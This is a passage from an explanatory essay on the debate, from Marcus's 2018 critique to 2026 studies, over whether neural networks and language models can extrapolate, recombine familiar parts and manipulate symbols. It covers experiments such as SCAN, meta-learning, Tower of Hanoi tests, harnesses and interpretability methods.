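Marcus defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Readers can immediately say whether they have one, and can work out that their parents probably no longer do. The definition amounts to a rule with two variables:

*x* is *y*'s schmister if *x* is *y*'s sister and 10 < age of *x* < 21

Because *x* and *y* can be anyone, a person who understands the rule needs few or no examples. In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning abstractions from a verbal definition.

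That is no longer true. If a user types the definition into a current language model, adds that Ann is 15 and has a brother called Ben, and asks whether Ben has a schmister, the answer will be yes. The model can also work out that he will stop having one in six years. In 2020, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-3 could use an invented word sensibly after being given its definition. The definition becomes part of the text the model is working from and does not change the model's connection strengths, so the model can use it only while it remains in that text, unless the harness saves it.

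"Schmister" has been on the internet since 2018, so it may be in models' training data, but anyone can repeat the test with a new word. A more serious limitation is that the definition combines two concepts the model has already learned, sisters and ages. Success shows that the model can combine familiar concepts in a simple way. The next section covers harder tests of that ability.

### What Marcus concluded

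Marcus wanted researchers to keep using deep learning and to treat it "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many". It worked well for classifying images or sounds when there was plenty of data. But he thought researchers would have to supplement it with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant machines with humanlike flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems. Some readers went further, including Tsimenidis (2020), who called the failure to extrapolate "absolute" in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*. Marcus, though, had accepted that built-in structure, such as the assumption in image networks that an object's position doesn't matter, could overcome this failure in particular cases.

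Marcus hoped to find the missing techniques in the study of children's minds and in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in explicit symbols and rules. He was less hopeful about letting networks learn from unlabelled data, for example by predicting the next frame of a film (large language models also learn by prediction). He thought such networks would still need huge amounts of data and lack explicit variables, and he saw no progress towards open-ended inference in this approach.

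### The arguments with LeCun and Bengio

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning and then chief AI scientist at Facebook, called the article "mostly wrong" on Twitter. They clashed again that November, after Marcus approvingly shared an interview in which Yoshua Bengio, another founder, said he wanted to extend deep learning to reasoning and to learning about causes. By Marcus's account in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), LeCun replied that Marcus hated deep learning and had no right to criticise it because he did not develop algorithms. Tom Dietterich, a founder of machine learning, made the better point that nobody had proved any formal limit on what deep learning could do. Marcus granted this but thought deep learning's repeated failures were strong evidence of a limit.

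Bengio agreed with Marcus that networks generalised poorly beyond the training distribution. But after the two debated in December 2019, he bet that variants of deep learning could do the symbol-like computing that people do, without the machinery of symbolic AI. He also wanted to build in very little. He accepted the assumption that position doesn't matter because it took only "three lines of code". Marcus replied that a modest number of genes builds a great deal of initial structure into the human brain, so engineers had no reason to limit themselves to a few built-in assumptions.

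### The hybrid proposal of 2020

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus tested GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. When he wrote that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the number now on the log as seventeen. When he wrote a story about leaving clothes at the dry cleaners, it continued by placing them "at my mom's house". Both answers were of the right kind, a number and a place, but GPT-2 did not keep track of the situation.

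He proposed that researchers build systems with four components:

1. A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, design, which combines learned networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs.
2. A large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal. The system would learn most of this but would start with basic frameworks for space, time and causality.
3. Methods of reasoning that apply this knowledge to new cases.
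4. Cognitive models, which are records of who and what is present in a situation, updated as things change.

In the frog example, a network would recognise what the sentences describe, and the system would record six frogs on the log. It would then apply the rules that leaving reduces a number and joining increases it, changing the record to four and then to seven. The same operations would work for any number of frogs, or for people on a bus.

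Marcus pointed to systems that already mixed the two approaches, such as AlphaGo, but he had no method for acquiring the knowledge. CYC, the largest attempt, had taken thousands of person-years since 1984 and had little commercial success. It could reason impressively about what Juliet expects Romeo to do, but only after people had translated the plot into logic by hand. GPT-2 had picked up some knowledge of fires and bottles from text without that work. Marcus admitted that the contrast was striking, but he thought GPT-2's knowledge was too unreliable to build on. Waiting for reasoning and cognitive models to emerge from ever more text, he wrote, was "like waiting for a miracle".

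Marcus also explained what would count against him. If someone built a network that worked, he said, researchers should check whether its parts corresponded to variables, values and operations. He would consider a match a victory for symbols as well as for networks, whatever the designers had intended, and the absence of any match a defeat for symbols. This partly answers the complaint that his position could never be refuted, although researchers would have to understand the network before they could make the comparison.

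### Do networks interpolate at all?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, attacked the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation that Marcus relied on. They counted a new case as interpolation only if it lies within the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest shape without dents that encloses them all. The hull of two points is the line between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions.

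In so many dimensions, new points hardly ever fall inside the hull. For a new image to do so, each of its pixel values must at least lie between the lowest and highest training values for that pixel. Suppose there are 100 training images and pixel values are random and independent. A new value is equally likely to have any rank among the 101, so the chance that it is neither the lowest nor the highest is 99/101, or about 98%. The chance that this holds for all 784 pixels is (99/101)⁷⁸⁴, about one in six million. Real pixels are not independent and real training sets are larger, but lying inside the hull is also a much stricter condition than this one. Synced's *Yann LeCun Team Challenges Current Beliefs on Interpolation and Extrapolation* (2021) reports the result that interpolation almost never happens above 100 dimensions. By this definition, a network that reads new handwriting correctly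 is extrapolating nearly all the time.

So "interpolation" was a poor name for what networks do well, but the objection does not remove the difference Marcus had found. Each ten-digit binary number is a corner of a ten-dimensional cube, and no corner lies inside the convex hull of the others. By the geometric definition, his network therefore extrapolated both when it copied a new even number correctly and when it failed on an odd one. Marcus's idea of a training space separates the two cases because it depends on whether each digit had taken that value in training. To apply it, however, someone must first list the relevant features, which is easy for binary digits, but nobody knows how to do it for photographs or internet text.

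The later paper *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that networks' predictions tend to approach a constant when inputs are far from the training data. This constant is often close to the best single answer one could give without seeing the input. Similarly, the last unit of Marcus's copying network stayed off whatever the input. A constant prediction may be safer than a wild guess, but it does not extend a rule to new inputs.

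### Wider training

A second reply is that engineers can bring more cases inside the training distribution. A network trained with the *Breakout* paddle at many heights would probably cope with a new height. Marcus accepted that this helps with images but thought it less useful for language, where the possible sentences and meanings are endless. Developers have since trained large language models on so much text that most everyday questions resemble something in it. If models fail only in rare cases, an inability to extrapolate matters less in practice.

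Marcus answered that rare cases keep arising. He described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, and the driver had to take over. Both sides may be right, since wider training can make failures rarer without removing their cause. Wider training also makes the dispute harder to settle, because if people outside the company don't know what a model was trained on, they can't tell whether a correct answer was memorised or whether a mistake concerns something the training text covered poorly.

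Critics also complained that Marcus kept finding new mistakes whenever a new model corrected the old ones. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker defended these examples as scientific probes and said Marcus did not have to rest his case on them as benchmarks. Pinker distinguished the engineering question of how to build better AI from the scientific question of how the mind works. A larger model that no longer makes a mistake is an engineering advance, but it may still work quite differently from a person.

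### Can a network learn to use symbols?

Browning and LeCun offered a third reply in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (June 2022). Children learn long multiplication by following rules for written symbols, such as starting with the right-hand column and carrying the extra digit. Browning and LeCun argued that a machine could likewise learn to manipulate symbols from examples, without engineers building in the rules. They agreed with Marcus that simply making networks larger would not produce humanlike intelligence.

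Marcus replied that August in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. He called LeCun's willingness to consider symbols "a monumental concession", because in 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had called for new methods to replace rule-based symbol manipulation. According to Noema's *Cognizant Machines*, the remaining disagreement was over where the ability to manipulate symbols comes from. Marcus held that either the ability is innate or something else innate makes it possible to acquire.

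LeCun's position does seem to have changed, but he conceded less than Marcus suggested. Marcus had claimed that intelligence requires operations over symbols and that deep learning needs other techniques to supply them. If an ordinary network can learn those operations from examples, that refutes only the second claim.

### "Hitting a wall"

The best-known version of Marcus's critique is his 2022 magazine essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In it he turned to criticizing scaling, the strategy of improving networks by making them larger and training them on more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found "scaling laws", regular improvements in how well language models predict text as their size and data grow. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that the laws were only observations that might stop holding. He wrote that deep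 learning "may already be running into scaling limits", and cited research in which larger models improved little in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

Marcus's favourite new evidence was a competition to play *NetHack*, a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon each time, so players cannot memorise it. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by a score of 3 to 1. He also described a test in which GPT-3 was given a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

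A month later OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which drew pictures from written descriptions, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman posted a picture it had made of deep learning hitting a wall. In August 2022 OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates. Marcus conceded in early 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, that GPT-4 had been another huge advance and that he had not foreseen how well a research assistant such as OpenAI's Deep Research might work. But he maintained that he had been right about "pure scaling". He noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had begun to question it too, and that recent gains had come from new techniques such as giving models more time to work on an answer.

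He also counted DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, as partly neurosymbolic because fixed rules checked some of its answers during training. That classification is doubtful because the rules do not seem to be in R1 itself. When Seidenberg and Elman trained a network with a rule-following teacher in 1999, Marcus agreed that the rule was not in the network.

### Models that write and run programs

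In June 2025 Marcus returned to the subject of the training distribution in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, which discussed a study by researchers at Apple. They tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude solved the puzzle less than 80% of the time with seven discs (127 moves) and almost never with eight (255 moves). If occasional slips were the only problem, a model that succeeded 80% of the time with seven discs would succeed about 64% of the time with eight, since the number of moves roughly doubles. Slips alone therefore don't seem to explain the drop. The Apple team also found that giving models the procedure for solving the puzzle did not help. Marcus acknowledged that many people also fail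 with eight discs, but he wanted AGI to be more reliable than people.

Marcus was more positive a month later in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. Models such as o3 could now write a Python program, run it and use the result. Another research group had found that this made them much better at puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, also did much better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, when it could use tools. Because Python runs on symbols and exact rules, Marcus concluded that the leading companies had adopted hybrids without admitting it. François Chollet, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that a model with a Python interpreter is neurosymbolic.

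By that definition they are right, and the results support Marcus's view that networks do better with symbolic tools. The results are weaker support for his 2020 programme, because these systems had no large store of explicit knowledge and no built-in framework for space or time. Engineers supplied the interpreter, but the network had learned to write the programs, much as Browning and LeCun would expect. Marcus doubted that attaching an interpreter to a language model would be enough for AGI, and noted that the programs often went wrong on unfamiliar problems. Other researchers still rejected hybrids. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake".

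### Failed predictions and open claims

Some of Marcus's predictions were wrong. He suggested in 2018 that deep learning might be approaching a wall and in 2022 that it might already be reaching diminishing returns, but much larger advances followed both times. In 2018 he also thought deep learning had little to offer on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, which language models now answer easily.

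Marcus predicted in 2020 that systems that do not reason over structured internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Today's language models are far better at keeping track of the frogs and laundry in his examples. Either they do this without such internal models, and the prediction was wrong, or training has given them such models, and something close to his miracle has happened. A later section describes what researchers have found inside trained networks.

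Other claims remain open. Researchers who control the training data can test whether networks fail outside their training distribution. They can also build frameworks for space, time and causality into one network but not another, and compare how much experience each needs. Marcus's claim that pure language models will not reach AGI is harder to test. If rule-checked training is enough to make a system a hybrid, as he suggested for R1, then hardly any leading model is still a pure language model, and nothing the hybrids achieve could refute his claim. A later section covers how he responded to the mathematics of 2026.

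## 2018–2026: Tests of recombining familiar parts in new ways

The easiest way to control a network's training data is to train it from scratch on a small artificial language, where researchers choose every example. Most of these experiments test compositionality by giving the network new combinations of familiar parts.

### Walking, running and jumping

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), presented at a conference in 2018, introduced SCAN, a language for testing whether a learner can recombine familiar parts in new ways. SCAN has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, and each command stands for exactly one sequence of actions.

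| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

The network processes a command word by word, then outputs the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent networks then standard in machine translation, which are related to the Elman network that Marcus had tested. The scores depended on which commands they kept out of training.

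| Commands kept for the test | Best average score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The first score is impressive, and one network still carried out about 93% of new commands correctly after training on only 4% of all the commands. In the last test, the networks trained many times on "jump" by itself and on every combination of the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run twice", but they could not then carry out "jump twice".

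"Turn left" went better because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so it appeared in many places in the training data. JUMP appeared only as the whole answer to a single word. Nothing in training indicated that "jump" was the same kind of word as "walk", and one network's internal code for "jump" was unlike its code for any other verb. The result resembles the failure of Marcus's network to copy odd numbers, but here the failure occurs inside the training space as he defined it, since some training commands had "jump" in first place and others had "twice" in second.

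Lake and Baroni then added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. With eight added, the best network got 38% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88%. A learner that had found the rule for "twice" would not need to practise it on each verb. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

They also found the problem in a small translation system. After training on 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation, the system could translate only one of eight sentences such as "you are daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which had appeared in its training data in 80 different constructions.

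*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) used combinations such as "jump around right", whose three words had all appeared in other combinations in training. Recurrent networks generalised considerably better on these, though still not systematically. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), networks of the kind used for images also did better, but their errors showed no pattern suggesting that they had mastered any of the rules.

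*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported that changing the architecture substantially improved performance. It also pointed out, in defence of the networks that failed, that they had learned a real regularity in the training set, where "jump" never occurred with another word. People ignore that regularity because they have learned how verbs are used.

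### Practice on 100,000 invented languages

In 2023 Lake and Baroni gave a network that kind of experience. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), published in *Nature*, they used a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers. They changed only how it trained. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC, and it works as follows:

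1. A program invents a tiny language at random. Four words each stand for a coloured circle, and three more do something to the words around them.
2. The network receives up to 14 instructions with their answers, followed by a new instruction without one.
3. It answers, and training adjusts its connections towards the intended answer.
4. The next language gives the words new meanings, so remembering what a word meant before is no help.

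After training the network on 100,000 such languages, the researchers froze its connections. It could then learn a new language only from the examples in its input, much as a language model uses Marcus's definition of a "schmister".

They gave the same new language to the network and to 25 people. "Dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Dax fep" meant three red circles, and "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green. "Kiki" swapped what came before it with what came after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red. To work out "wif blicket dax kiki lug", a person has to interpret the first three words and then put the blue circle in front, which gives blue, green, red, green.

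| | People | MLC network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave each word one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The network's figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs, with answers picked at random according to the probabilities it assigned them. When it always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes.

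MLC's training answers deliberately included typical human mistakes at about the human rate, which makes its resemblance to people less surprising. A symbolic program with the correct grammar and the same human biases predicted people's answers as well as MLC did. In a second experiment, 29 other people guessed the meanings of invented instructions without any examples. After training on some of these people's guesses, MLC predicted the rest better than the symbolic program did.

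Lake and Baroni also returned to SCAN. An ordinary transformer, the newer type of network, got 99.3% of the "jump" combinations wrong. The same type of network got 0.2% wrong when trained with MLC, which here meant shuffling the meanings of words during training. But it failed on every command in the length test. It also failed on all three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark, which asks for the logical form of English sentences.

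The obvious objection is that MLC widened the training distribution but did not remove the network's dependence on it. Lake and Baroni largely agree. They write that the method can handle new instructions in a new language if that language resembles those the network has practised on, but that it does not extend to unpractised kinds of generalisation. They also accept that no child learns from a long series of artificial grammars, and suggest only that children, too, may get better at combining words because they practise it.

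Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why a mind that can think one thought must be able to think related ones. In MLC, this ability depends on what the network has practised. When Lake and Baroni trained the same transformer only to repeat answers it had been shown, it predicted people's responses very poorly. So Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that being a network does not guarantee the ability. But people's systematicity might also come from experience, in which case explaining it would not require a language of thought.

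Later work supports the method beyond one laboratory task. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, networks with similar training handled new pairings of colours and animals. Like people, they did better when examples of the same kind were grouped together than when they were mixed with others.

### Larger problems for large language models

SCAN is little use for testing a commercial language model, which may have been trained on text about it. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem combination leakage. They avoid it by showing the model every case and asking for the rule. In their task, a string of four letters determines a grid of 16 cells, with each letter controlling four of them. The model is given all 16 possible strings with their grids and has to write a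 program that produces the grids. A program scores 100 if it correctly defines what each letter does, and 0 if it only lists the 16 answers.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 57 for a square block, 27 for a column and 1 for scattered cells, though the rule was equally simple in all four versions. o3-mini's programs hardly ever gave a wrong grid, but for scattered cells they were close to a table of stored answers, like Block's machine. All the models in this study date from early 2025 or before, so today's models may well do better.

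The best-known test of larger problems is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, whose results on the Tower of Hanoi Marcus had publicised. The paper used that puzzle and three others to compare models that write out their reasoning with similar models that answer directly. The direct models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their length limits.

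Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude as a co-author. He argued that the answers to the largest puzzles were too long for the models to write out. A tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, and the models could write at most 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When he asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models wrote one. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of travellers cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. The Apple team had counted the models' attempts at these puzzles as failures.

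Lawsen later said that his reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but he was right about the river crossings. His argument about the length limit is weaker. Claude failed at a tower of eight discs, which needs about 2,550 tokens at roughly ten tokens a move, far below the limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models still had trouble at around eight discs when they could work in stages, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the test used only solvable puzzles. The river-crossing result therefore no longer stands, while the Tower of Hanoi result holds for the models of early 2025 when they had to write every move themselves.

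It does not show that the individual moves were too hard. Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to solve a tower of 20 discs in 1,048,575 moves without an error. They made each move a separate task. They gave several fresh copies of the model the rule, the current position and the previous move, and the copies voted on the next move.

One reason for failure on long problems is that errors accumulate. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that practising the steps separately is not enough to prevent this. In one of their tasks, the model starts with the list 1, 2, 3 and has to insert 4 at position 2, delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. (Positions count from 0, so the answer is 2, 5, 4, 3.)

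Models trained on single operations got better at them but hardly improved on sequences of operations, especially when insertions and deletions alternated. Part of the reason is that the middle of a sequence can involve lists that single-operation training never covered. Models trained on whole sequences improved at both, but their accuracy on sequences fell as the problems grew beyond the sizes used in training. The models were small, with at most eight billion connections, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

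### Why seeing less can help a model learn the right rule

A network can also pass a test of new combinations without combining anything. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply a sequence of operations to a string of letters, such as keeping the vowels, finding the most common letter and sorting. Different orders of these operations can give the same answer. For "banana" the answer is "a" in any order, so a network that learned to give the most common vowel when trained on one order will appear to have recombined the operations when tested on another. When the researchers removed such coincidences, networks trained only on final answers scored close to zero.

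A natural remedy is to train the network on the steps as well. Today's models do much of their work in a reasoning trace, where they write out intermediate results before answering. But *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a full trace can itself provide a shortcut.

They compare two ways of working out an expression such as add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result counts. In the usual way, the network writes every step into one long text and can look back at all of it. The alternative, a recursive language model, starts a new text for each subtask:

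1. The main text contains the whole expression. The network asks for the value of square(double(2)).
2. A second text opens with only that request in it, and the network asks for double(2).
3. A third text opens, containing only double(2). The network answers 4, and this text closes.
4. In the second text the network squares 4 and returns 6, the last digit of 16.
5. In the main text it adds 1 and answers 7.

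The same network does all the work, but while it is doubling 2 it cannot see the rest of the problem.

If the test problems resemble those in training, hiding the rest makes little difference. Yang and colleagues analyse an idealised learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits its examples. If the true rule takes *L* bits to write down and there are *n* examples, then with probability 1 − *δ*

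error ≤ (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*

With 95% probability, a 1,000-bit rule learned from 100,000 examples has an error of at most 0.7%. A network that sees the full trace can also learn to ignore everything outside the current subtask, which lengthens its rule by only a roughly constant factor. Doubling the rule's length would raise the limit on the error to 1.4%, and more data would lower it.

The preference for short rules leads to errors on problems unlike those in training. Suppose a learner must recognise strings in which some 0s are followed by the same number of 1s, and trains on every string of up to four digits. Of these, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings fits all the examples and is shorter than a rule for counting and comparing, but it rejects 000111. A full trace allows many more short rules of this sort, such as copying a number that happened to match the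 answer throughout training.

Yang and colleagues prove that if the learner's rule for full traces is shorter than the shortest rule that uses only the current subtask, then it answers some training subtask correctly in its original trace but wrongly by itself. Suppose the learner's rule gave the same answer to each training subtask with or without the rest of the trace. It would then be a rule that uses only the subtask and fits the training data, so it could not be shorter than the shortest such rule. A network that reads only the subtask cannot fail in this way, because it never receives the surrounding text.

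Real networks do not literally search for the shortest rule, so the researchers also trained the same six-layer transformer in both ways on traces of up to 595 tokens, then tested it on longer ones.

| Length of the test trace, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Separate texts | One full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
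| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The answers are single digits, so the last scores in the right-hand column are about what guessing would give. Scores in the other column fall at the end because some of the separate texts were by then also longer than any in training.

To test whether shortcuts were to blame, the researchers planted shortcuts in the training problems. In one set, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. The network with the full trace scored 100% on such problems. When the value and the answer no longer matched, it scored 7.0% and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time. The network with separate texts scored 87.3%.

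Separate texts do not help the network with a subtask that is itself new. The training examples also marked where each subtask began and ended, so the network did not have to discover how to divide up a problem. People supplied that division, which is an inductive bias of the kind Marcus wanted and DeepMind's researchers hoped to minimize.

### What a harness adds

A harness, the software around a language model, can let an existing model handle a long text in separate pieces. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied a harness that stores a long document as data instead of giving it to the model directly. The model writes a program that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers. Each copy therefore gets a short, familiar task, even if the whole task is unlike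 anything in training.

They trained a model from the Qwen family by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks faster but improved less on the long ones. With the recursive harness, its results on long tasks closely followed those on short ones. For some tasks, such as following links through a network of points, letting the model write a program was enough, since the same program works at any length. The fresh copies mattered for tasks that require a judgement about every item, such as sorting thousands of questions by topic.

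Some of what the model learned also carried over to new subjects. After training on finding texts with a similar writing style, it became better at finding similar mathematical problems. But the transfer was much weaker on eight harder benchmarks that shared no obvious method with the training tasks.

| Average score on the eight benchmarks | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
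| Model in the recursive harness | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| The same after training on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |

The harness made the older model perform worse, and training only restored it to its level without the harness. The newer model gained a great deal from the harness and little from the extra training. A better result, 58.5, came from training on artificial tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had designed with the types of benchmark in mind. Zhang and colleagues call such harnesses neurosymbolic. The harnesses resemble the hybrids that Marcus recommended in 2020, although the model still had to learn when and how to use the symbolic part.

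They also chained four tasks together, so that the model had to solve each one to receive the next. A model that could solve nearly all of the tasks separately completed 55% of the chains. When the researchers advised it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself each time, it completed 47%. After they trained it to do so, it completed 78%.

### Programming in obscure languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested language models on 80 standard problems in five obscure programming languages. One of them, Brainfuck, was designed to be difficult and has only eight commands, each a single character. To print the letter A, a Brainfuck program has to raise a memory cell to 65, the letter's code number, one step at a time or with a loop. GitHub lists 684,596 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare, another of the five, whose programs look like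 the script of a play. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, so they could use the required methods and lacked only familiarity with the obscure languages.

The models received full documentation and, in some versions of the test, up to five rounds of feedback from running their programs. The best score in any obscure language was 11.2%, and nearly all the problems solved were easy. Giving the models three worked examples raised scores by less than a percentage point on average. In Brainfuck the models often wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing, while in Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, they rarely wrote a valid program.

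These scores were soon out of date. In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested models with ordinary programming tools on the same problems in four of the languages (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*). The models could keep files, run their programs any number of times and submit up to three answers. Both studies tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

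| Language | GPT-5.4 with at most five rounds of feedback | GPT-5.4 with full programming tools |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

The strongest models often produced Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code by writing a Python program to generate it, and they corrected the Python when something went wrong. In Python they could name each memory cell and reuse a working piece of arithmetic, whereas in Brainfuck they had to keep track of every position. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed.

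Nobody had told the models to do this. When the researchers forbade it, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. But GPT-5.4 had solved only five in the earlier study, so testing programs freely must also have helped.

Weaker models gained almost nothing from a written description of the method. With a small library of Python helpers, GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 5 Brainfuck problems to 53 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 to 64, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7. The two models that improved had lacked the skill to build the tool themselves, since the description alone had barely helped them.

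*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* reports that models use a similar trick in less familiar mainstream languages, where they also tend to try out their solutions in Python first. This arguably avoids the unfamiliar problem by turning it into a familiar one, but it seems a reasonable way to recombine known skills. People do much the same when they draft a letter in their own language before translating it. However, programmers have published tools that generate Brainfuck, and the models' training data may have described them. Tasks that nobody has written about, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games discussed in a later section, are a stricter test.

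### The network, its training and its surroundings

The 2023 SCAN results separate the effect of a network's architecture from the effect of its training better than any earlier experiment in this dispute. Two transformers of the same type got 99% and 0.2% of the "jump" combinations wrong because they were trained differently. A generic network can therefore learn to recombine words through ordinary backpropagation, without built-in symbols, but ordinary training on a fixed set of examples does not reliably teach it to do so.

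This result goes against the broad reading of Marcus's argument, that such networks cannot learn general operations at all. It does not refute his narrower point about untrained units, because every word and circle in the MLC test had also occurred in training. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their network cannot produce a symbol it has never used.

Architecture matters because it can affect which rule a network learns. Yang and colleagues' network had the same data and could represent the right rule whether or not it saw the full trace, but hiding irrelevant text changed which rule it learned. Critics and defenders who argue only about whether a network could compute something in principle overlook this effect.

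It remains unclear how a system learns to divide a problem into parts when nobody has divided it already. Yang and colleagues marked the divisions in the training data, and the skill transferred only weakly to Zhang and colleagues' harder benchmarks. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 found a good division without help, but only OpenAI and Anthropic know how many examples of people doing the same thing were in the models' training data.

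## 2019–2026: What trained networks compute inside

Zednik hoped that explainable AI would one day reveal which algorithms trained computers use. Researchers can now find this out for a few tasks, because a network is much easier to examine than a brain. They can record every unit's activity, change any part of the network and run the same calculation again.

### Reading, altering and tracing

A probe is a small program trained to extract a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For example, researchers can record a network's activity after each move of a board game and train a probe to identify which pieces are on which squares. If the probe works on new games, the activity must contain that information in some form, though the network may not use it. A powerful probe may also have computed the board position itself from traces of the moves, so researchers try the same probe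 on an untrained network or restrict it to a weighted sum of the units' activities.

Researchers test whether a network uses information by altering the activity that seems to encode it. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes two such tests on networks trained to do arithmetic. One keeps only the activity thought to perform the calculation and checks that the network still succeeds, while the other deletes only that activity and checks that the network fails. Edits that don't have the expected effect are harder to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports edits that did not support a simple account of how language models carry digits, but adds that the network may still contain information about the carries.

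Both methods require researchers to guess what to look for, but tracing can suggest candidates. Researchers break the network's activity into "features", patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then estimate how strongly each feature raises or lowers the others and draw a diagram of the route from input to answer.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
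|---|---|---|
| Reading out information | The activity contains the information | Whether the network uses it |
| Altering activity | The altered part affects the answer | Whether other parts do the same job, and whether the edit pushed the network into an abnormal state |
| Tracing influence | A likely chain of steps for one input | How much the diagram omits, and whether other inputs take the same route |

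### Addition on a clock face

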